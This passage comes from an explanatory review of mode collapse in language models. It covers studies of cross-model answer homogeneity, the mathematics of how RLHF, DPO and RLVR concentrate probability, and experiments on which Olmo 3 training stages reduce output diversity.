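Differences in format do not explain the gap. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them on the Alternative Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

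Switching companies also added almost no variety. The average distance between five Llama models was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between the models from different companies. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could have missed a small difference. It later appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026).

Some participants may have used chatbots, but this would probably have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

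*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides newer evidence that does not depend on embeddings. Between July and October 2026, Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Each model answered most prompts eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for a tool, they answered "hammer" 95% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

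Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using published records of the first example people gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named oak as their first example of a tree. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for people.

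The human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. The models gave one answer to a slightly different question, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In one case, naming countries, the students were more uniform than the models. 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

### Possible causes of the agreement

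One possible explanation, which Wenger suggests in heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, is that companies train their base models on much the same web text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested part of this idea in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by asking three base models to complete metaphors. The answers were fairly varied after a plain opening, but when the text began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's response might, each model tended to repeat certain answers.

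| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

The shared shadows and bridges suggest that some agreement exists before post-training. Parikh found the same with one-word answers. Given about six of the most popular answers in each category, base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

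Web text is probably not the whole explanation. Two of the three base models most often compared time to a thief, but thieves appeared in under 5% of the time metaphors from the 43 tuned models. Differences in the prompts and models could account for some of this gap, but post-training may also have made models more likely to compare time to a river.

Word frequency does not predict the models' favourite answers either. In Parikh's study, the most common answer was also the category's most frequent word in English text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 answers when he asked for a vegetable. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the base models' training data, so the source of the shared preferences remains unknown.

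A second explanation is that companies use similar post-training data. "Serendipity" is a suggestive case. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose this word in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but after SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of them, an imaginary tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so he could not establish that they caused the preference.

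Fortier and colleagues changed the training data by fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, adding one metaphor for each topic. If the new metaphor used the comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, although five to seven copies of the time metaphor did. Shared examples could therefore easily strengthen a common preference, and could create a new one if repeated enough. The experiment could not show whether companies' private datasets overlap enough to do this.

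Companies may also train on each other's outputs, either deliberately or because chatbot text is now part of the web. *AI and creativity* (2024), a page by Wenger's research group, Argus Lab, predicts that scraping such text will affect later models. Deliberate use does happen, as with the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think. Names such as Elara may have spread this way.

Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from other models as possible causes, but they did not test either. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would involve training copies of one base model, each on examples from a different company's assistant, and checking whether each copy's most common answers came to match that assistant's.

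The remaining explanation is that the people who rate responses have similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each response or pair of responses. These raters often disagreed, which counts against a strong shared taste. A mild average preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, could still push every company's model in the same direction.

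The researchers also compared the human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and models acting as judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed or rated the responses about equally. This could contribute to collapse, because if a reward model scores one of several equally good responses highest, the assistant is trained to favour that response.

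The correlation may be weaker partly because responses that divide raters tend to have middling average scores, and a correlation usually falls when one of the two quantities barely varies. The comparison also does not show whether different companies' reward models give higher scores to the same responses, which would be necessary for this to make the companies' models give similar answers.

Preference tuning is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for one-word answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT raised the share of answers that matched the overall favourite from 23% to 54%, and DPO then raised it only to 58%. In Tulu 3 8B, DPO slightly reduced the share. Serendipity also fell from 14% to 7% in Olmo 3.1 after DPO. Human taste could still influence the answers through the choice of SFT examples.

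### Habits that differ between companies

Models from different companies still have some preferences of their own, such as Gemini's for the name Aris Thorne and Claude's for Elena Vasquez. Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were by averaging −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the answer's estimated probability among the answers of all the other models. Each extra point means an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30, and 32% of its answers were ones that no other model gave.

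Some high scores came from varied sampling rather than from different top answers. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at temperature 1 but 0.94 at temperature 0, the lowest score of any model in that test. Claude Fable 5 gave unusual answers more consistently. It chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, while the usual answers were cheddar and apple.

Models from the same family also shared uncommon answers. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the study, the model with the most similar uncommon answers came from the same family. Parikh estimated that this would happen for about 43 models if relatives shared only a general tendency to give uncommon answers. The difference is evidence that families share particular uncommon answers, but 37 models had their closest match in another family.

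Newer models are not consistently more alike. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models generally moved closer to the common answers with successive releases, while several Claude models from 2026 moved away from them. When models don't give the most common answer, they often give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup named mustard.

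## How preference training and reinforcement learning concentrate probability

The mathematics of training partly explains why a model's most common answer so often displaces all the others. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust a model to raise its average score, and at common settings the best way to do that is to give the top-scoring response almost every time. Shared training data may explain why models from different companies have the same most common answers, but it does not explain why those answers displace the others.

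### The objective and its optimum

For a given request, let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives response *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability that the model in training gives it, and *r*(*y*) its reward. RLHF looks for the probabilities *p* that maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)].

The first sum is the average reward, and the second, multiplied by β, is the KL penalty.

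Since *r*(*y*) equals β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

−β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / (*p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))].

The terms *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) do not usually add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, *Z*, turns them into a probability distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between *p* and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is

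*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

The optimum therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results. *Z* cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so their odds are the reference model's odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

DPO has the same optimum, although it uses no separate reward model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the derivation. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log [*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between two responses' rewards to predict how often raters will prefer one to the other. *Z* cancels again in the difference, so developers can fit *p* directly to the raters' choices.

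### Small differences in reward

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the reward gap divided by β is 2, so the better answer becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, which is an 88/12 split. With β at 0.02, the ratio is e⁵ (about 148), and the split is 99/1.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. They conclude that the objective itself often specifies a concentrated distribution, so a loss of variety need not mean that training has gone wrong. More computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that distribution.

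*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but by its standard a model avoids collapse even if a response's probability falls to one in 10⁴³, which is too low for any user ever to see it.

In RLHF, the reward gap between two answers comes from raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share *s* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the gap is log [*s*/(1 − *s*)]. Substituting this gap into the optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If 70% prefer A, β is 0.1 and the reference model has no preference, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that RLHF and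 DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

RLHF can turn a nearly even split in preferences into one-sided output. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who prefer one response to another by 51% to 49%. With no KL penalty, the optimal model always gives the majority's choice. With a β of 0.1 it does so 60% of the time, and with a β of 0.01, 98% of the time. At a β of 1, it would reproduce the 51/49 split exactly, provided the reference model gave both responses equally often.

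How much this matters depends on why the raters disagree. They may all find A slightly better but sometimes misjudge, in which case a model that always answers A serves everyone well. The same comparison data can also arise when 30% of people consistently want B, and always answering A then fails all of those people.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* points out that a single β controls two incentives. The negative of the KL penalty equals β times the entropy of the model's responses plus β times their average log-probability under the reference model. The first term favours variety, and the second favours text that is likely under the reference model. Lowering β so that the model can drop the reference model's unwanted behaviour therefore also weakens the incentive for variety. The paper proposes weighting the two terms separately. But an entropy bonus does not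 remove the sensitivity to small gaps, since on its own, with a weight of 0.02, it would give the same 99/1 split as above.

### Reversing the KL penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over responses from the model in training, while forward KL averages over responses from the reference model. A common intuition is that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL makes it cover all of them.

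GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to cases where the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so the outcome depends on the target. They show that with a forward KL penalty the optimum is β*p*₀(*y*) / (Λ − *r*(*y*)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

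The table applies both formulas to the two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

| β | Optimum with reverse KL | Optimum with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% / 27% | 71% / 29% |
| 0.05 | 88% / 12% | 81% / 19% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% / 0.7% | 91% / 9% |
| 0.001 | 100% / 0%, after rounding | 99.5% / 0.5% |

Forward and reverse KL penalties both concentrate probability on the better-scoring answer as β falls, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main claim. But the direction of the KL still affects how strongly they do so. At a β of 0.001, the weaker answer would appear about once in 200 responses with forward KL and effectively never with reverse KL.

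*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers trying to prevent diversity loss in RLVR have neglected the alternatives to reverse KL. A different penalty can preserve more of the lower-scoring answers, but it cannot by itself make the target distribution even.

### Imbalances in the reference model

When two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. Such ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically scores 1 and every incorrect one 0.

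A reference model might solve a mathematics problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare one 5% of the time, and give wrong answers the other 50%. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the two methods rise towards 90% and 10%. The common method is nine times as likely as the rare one before and after training, whatever the value of β. The forward KL formula gives the same result.

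GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability, which is a stricter standard than keeping the variety the model already had. In this example the correct solutions are exactly as varied as before, so the objective has preserved an existing imbalance. Their remedy changes the target by raising the reward for good responses that the reference model rarely gives.

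When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the reference model produced the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. The simulation results matched this prediction: the lower-reward answer was more likely at 0.15, and the higher-reward answer was more likely at 0.10.

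The reference model's probabilities can thus outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee as a suggested drink, but the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea. With β at 1, the optimal model still suggests coffee about 42 times as often as tea. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where a preference virtually disappears, "preference collapse". They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove the bias.

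Xiao and colleagues tested whether real reference models are this lopsided by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability for one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is normally far less likely than a short one.

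That explanation also weakens the evidence that minority opinions disappear. An opinion's probability is the total probability of all the texts that express it, and a longer answer usually has many more possible wordings. A particular paragraph recommending tea could be a million times less likely than "I would suggest coffee" even if the model recommends the two drinks equally often. A more direct test would count how often each opinion appears in the model's responses before and after training.

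### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself can favour responses that the reference model already gives often. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore have a typicality bias, and they represent it by writing the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*),

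where *u*(*y*) is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Their version also has a noise term, but it is the same for every response to a request and cancels. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*u*(*y*)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then simply raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Any positive α makes the distribution more concentrated, and a smaller β strengthens the effect.

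The table shows what happens to four equally good jokes. The power is 2 when α equals β, and 6 when α is five times β.

| | Reference model | Power 2 | Power 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Joke C | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Joke D | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Effective number of jokes | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The effect resembles a lower temperature, except that it applies to whole responses and not to each token separately.

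Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute each response's average log-probability per token. They then fitted a regression to predict which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

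The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one response was more typical by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs, its odds of being the more helpful were multiplied by 1.42 to 1.47, which would raise an even chance to about 59%. In all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

The association is clear, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. Clear, complete and well-organised answers may be more helpful and more predictable, so some of the estimated bias may reflect quality. The regression on matched pairs also did not adjust for length.

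A second test used five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response a higher likelihood in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%, and the test did not control for quality. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, which are not evidence about human raters.

Putting the fitted α directly into the formula would exaggerate its effect. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power would be 6.7 and Joke A would rise from 40% to 87%. But the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If each joke has 20 tokens, the whole-response figure is 20 times the average, so the matching α is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. The power is then about 1.3, and Joke A rises only to 44%. For 500-token responses,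 the power would be about 1.01.

The real effect could be larger or smaller than this. A reward model may exaggerate or weaken its raters' bias, and developers may rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a given β. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality with base models, whereas the reference model is usually the SFT model. Estimating the effect in a real training run would require fitting α to that run's reward model, using whole-response probabilities from its reference model.

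Zhang and colleagues claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. If it were the only cause, a tuned model's favourite among equally good answers would always be the base model's favourite. Ansari found no such close link in random-number tests, and tuned models compared time to a river while two base models most often compared it to a thief. These comparisons measure the combined effect of all post-training, so typicality bias may still contribute, but something else must determine many of the favourites.

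### Imitating a narrow set of examples

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to maximise, and its training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its examples. A 70/30 split in the data should therefore produce a 70/30 split in the responses. The responses can still be concentrated if the examples are. GPT-4o, for example, answered 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a random number, and a model that perfectly imitated those answers would be just as repetitive.

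SFT datasets also often contain only one response to a request. The model can reduce its loss by putting all its probability on that response, even if many others would have been fine. Training on many different examples of similar requests could teach the model to vary its answers to new requests, but if the examples share a template, it could learn the template.

*PRISM* (2026) describes this issue in mathematics and code, where training on one solution per problem leaves out many valid approaches. According to the paper, adding solutions is not enough if training then collapses them into one dominant approach.

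GX-Chen and colleagues mention algorithms that sample responses from a model, keep the high-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them. This selection can concentrate probability quickly. With the two equally likely answers that have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a developer who keeps the best of every four samples will keep the weaker answer only when all four samples contain it, so its share falls from 50% to about 6%. If the model imitates the kept samples perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the share falls below 0.01%.

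### How one of several equally good answers can win

When developers omit the KL penalty, as they did in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Think, the formula for the optimum does not determine how the model divides probability among correct answers. Always giving the same correct answer earns the same average reward as giving all the correct answers equally often, so the model's eventual behaviour depends on the course of training.

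Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training favours whichever answer is already ahead. They analyse a simplified model in which each answer *i* has its own adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities in the same way as a language model's token scores do. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, answer *i*'s score rises at the rate

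*pᵢ* (*rᵢ* − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the current average reward. The factor *pᵢ* is there because the model learns from an answer only when it produces it. A common correct answer therefore gets more reinforcement than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer earns 0.2 more than average. The first answer's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens.

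| Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 2% | 73% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |

If training had only removed the wrong answer, the split would have been 62.5/37.5. The drift is much slower when mistakes are rare, because the correct answers then barely exceed the average. Cutting errors from 2% to 0.1% takes more than ten times as long as cutting them from 20% to 2%.

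Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards, but their equation implies exceptions. If every possible answer has the same reward, none exceeds the average and the probabilities don't change. Two correct answers that start with equal probability also remain equal, although random sampling would soon make them unequal in practice. The paper's abstract gives a different rule: the log of the odds between two answers changes in proportion to the difference between their rewards. Under that rule, the odds between two equally rewarded answers would never change.

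A KL penalty also changes the equation by adding a term that pulls the odds back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues describe the result as independent of such penalties, but with enough training in this simplified setting, the pull would restore the original ratio between equally good answers. Real language models also differ from this setting because their responses share the same weights, so reinforcing one response can make similar ones more likely.

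Sinha and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others in the same group. Thirty-five paths led to one endpoint and seven to the other. The agent found both endpoints early on, but by the end of training it went to the one with more paths nearly every time. A language model might similarly come to favour an idea that it can express in many more ways than another.

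The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on three kinds of reasoning problem with a known set of valid answers. Samples from the models trained with GRPO covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the answer appeared in its group, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. This suggests that the way standard training weights common answers was limiting variety. The comparison does not include the model before training, so it does not show how much variety GRPO removed.

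TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) suggested earlier, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, that the update rule might contribute to collapse. They proposed a variant that moves a model only a fixed amount for a given reward, but described their results beyond the simplest settings as mixed.

### Training beyond or short of the optimum

In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training concentrated probability more than the optimum does. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was correct. The optimum keeps the starting model's odds between the two numbers, but at several values of β, all but one of the runs with standard training ended with the model giving only one number. In most of these runs, that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. That initial preference cannot explain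 a run that ended with 2, but chance differences early in training could, if the training then reinforced them.

DPO can also keep widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses for as long as training lasts. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the loss for one comparison as log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). In standard DPO, Δ is how much training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The gradient that increases Δ is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the gradient is still at 54% of its initial strength when the odds have grown 22,000-fold.

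If many raters judged the same pair and disagreed, their opposing choices would eventually balance. But if a pair appears only once in the data, the preference looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the model raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The learning rate and the number of training steps help determine how concentrated the model becomes. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early can reduce the bias in RLHF too, but the training target remains biased.

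Some training runs remove little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model and drew ten responses to each test request. GRPO reduced semantic diversity from 0.220 to 0.193, but the average number of distinct responses barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so earlier stages may have removed much of its variety.

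## Which training stages and which data reduce diversity

In theory, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning can each concentrate a model's probability on a few responses. To find out which do so in practice, researchers compare versions of the same model saved after successive stages. They also need to know how the developer trained each version. The first public dispute on the subject went wrong because outsiders lacked this information.

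### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In 2022, a writer known as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd repetition in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas the original GPT-3 gave a fairly even spread with a slight preference for 42. When asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no one answer and that everyone had to decide for themselves. If janus changed a sentence in the middle of that reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending.

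A reader who repeated the question about bugs found that the model hedged about 36% of the time and gave a plain yes about half the time, so this example was less extreme than it looked. The more serious error was that janus, like most people who discussed the model, blamed RLHF, which OpenAI had not used to train it. According to OpenAI's later documentation, the company used SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model responses that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

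In 2023, researchers at Conjecture tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not favour 97. The base model's answers were not consistently the most varied across four random-number prompts. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might preserve variety, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

Their result does not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse in general. A random number is a very short answer, whereas a model writing a story can have many options for each next word and still tell the same story every time. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled a GPT model that his team had accidentally over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party.

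The training of text-davinci-002 also combined features of SFT and preference tuning. OpenAI kept only top-rated model responses, so the raters' preferences shaped the model without any reinforcement learning.

### Early controlled comparisons

For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained their own summarisation models, so they knew what each stage involved. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and summaries, then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. For general instructions, they used existing models that another team had trained in a similar way. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 inputs at temperature 1 and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical content.

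The RLHF models gave substantially less varied responses to the same input than the SFT models did. On some measures, their responses to different inputs were also more alike. But RLHF improved performance on unfamiliar material, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts.

Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their comparison does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed. Their summarisation examples came from a large collection of Reddit posts, presumably by many different people. SFT on such data may leave a lot of variety for RLHF to remove.

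O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured every step of a controlled training run. They distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished responses, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This matters for the dispute over text-davinci-002 because the Conjecture researchers measured only the spread of next-token predictions.

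### Three lines of Olmo 3

The most detailed study so far of which training stages reduce diversity was published by Karouzos and colleagues in April 2026. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. The versions form three training lines that start from the same base model.

The developers trained the Think line with SFT on responses from two models, then DPO, then RLVR. For the Instruct line, they took the Think model after SFT and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, using responses from several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They then applied DPO and RLVR. For the six RL-Zero versions, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

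The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came from SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO also removed a lot, partly because the model had more variety left when DPO began. This does not explain the whole difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety in the Instruct line (about 37%) than in the Think line (about 11%).

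The second round of SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The −38% is relative to the base model, so this round raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. SFT can therefore restore diversity as well as remove it.

As with stories, lexical diversity rose for summaries of Reddit posts and for questions about contested values, where the score went from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model. But lexical and semantic diversity both fell for school mathematics and programming problems.

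The lexical score may have risen partly because base models often get stuck repeating a phrase at low temperatures, which lowers their score. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's outputs would probably have been more varied in meaning too, so the study may understate the loss of that variety.

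### The breadth of the training data

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large loss of diversity in the Think line to its examples coming from only two models, since two models with related training tend to answer similarly. The recovery in the Instruct line fits this explanation, because its examples came from more models.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also found that fine-tuning on model-written text from diverse sources can reduce the loss of variety. But the two Olmo datasets differ in more than their number of sources. The Instruct examples contain no written reasoning and include requests to use software tools, and the three named sources are all OpenAI models. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same requests, one with responses from two models and the other with responses from ten.

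Broader data also did not help on every task. On questions about contested values, the final Instruct model scored 0.090 for semantic diversity and the final Think model 0.091, compared with 0.408 for the base model. Averaged over all tasks, the two lines also ended at similar levels. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how suddenly a model loses variety, but not how much it has left at the end. Two lines that share their first round of SFT are weak evidence for such a general claim.

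In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the training method but kept the data deliberately one-sided. They took questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group, and trained models to prefer one side. With SFT, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. The preference extended to questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover.

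DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 also moved the models towards the side they were trained on, so all three methods can turn one-sided data into one-sided answers. Their effects may differ when the data is mixed, because RLHF at a low β exaggerates majority preferences.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of the two options matched the requested view. Training them further on only this matching task restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. A user therefore cannot always get a lost perspective back by asking for it, though the model may need little training to express it again.

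### Removing the written reasoning

The Think and Instruct models differ in format as well as data, because Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this step causes the loss of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered immediately. In both conditions, the researchers compared only the final answers.

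They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that training built the narrowing into the model's weights. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
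| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

Removing the Think model's reasoning restored most of the lost diversity in its summaries of Reddit posts, but the summaries also got worse. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the share of the model's summaries preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from poor summaries that differ in their flaws.

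### Lost errors and lost correct answers

If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a mathematics problem and a tuned model gives the right one every time, diversity falls but nobody loses anything useful. To separate this effect from the narrowing of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks that a program can check and computed semantic diversity over all 16 responses, then over only the correct ones.

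The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of the tasks. The last column shows the fall in diversity among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
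| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was among failed attempts. On IFEval, which asks for things like a certain number of paragraphs, most of the loss was among responses that followed the rules. The HumanEval figure is the least certain, because measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two to the same problem, and the base model rarely solved those problems.

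The paper's summary gives somewhat different shares, including 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. Its 38% for MBPP does not match the scores in the paper's appendix. The two parts of the split may be swapped, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%.

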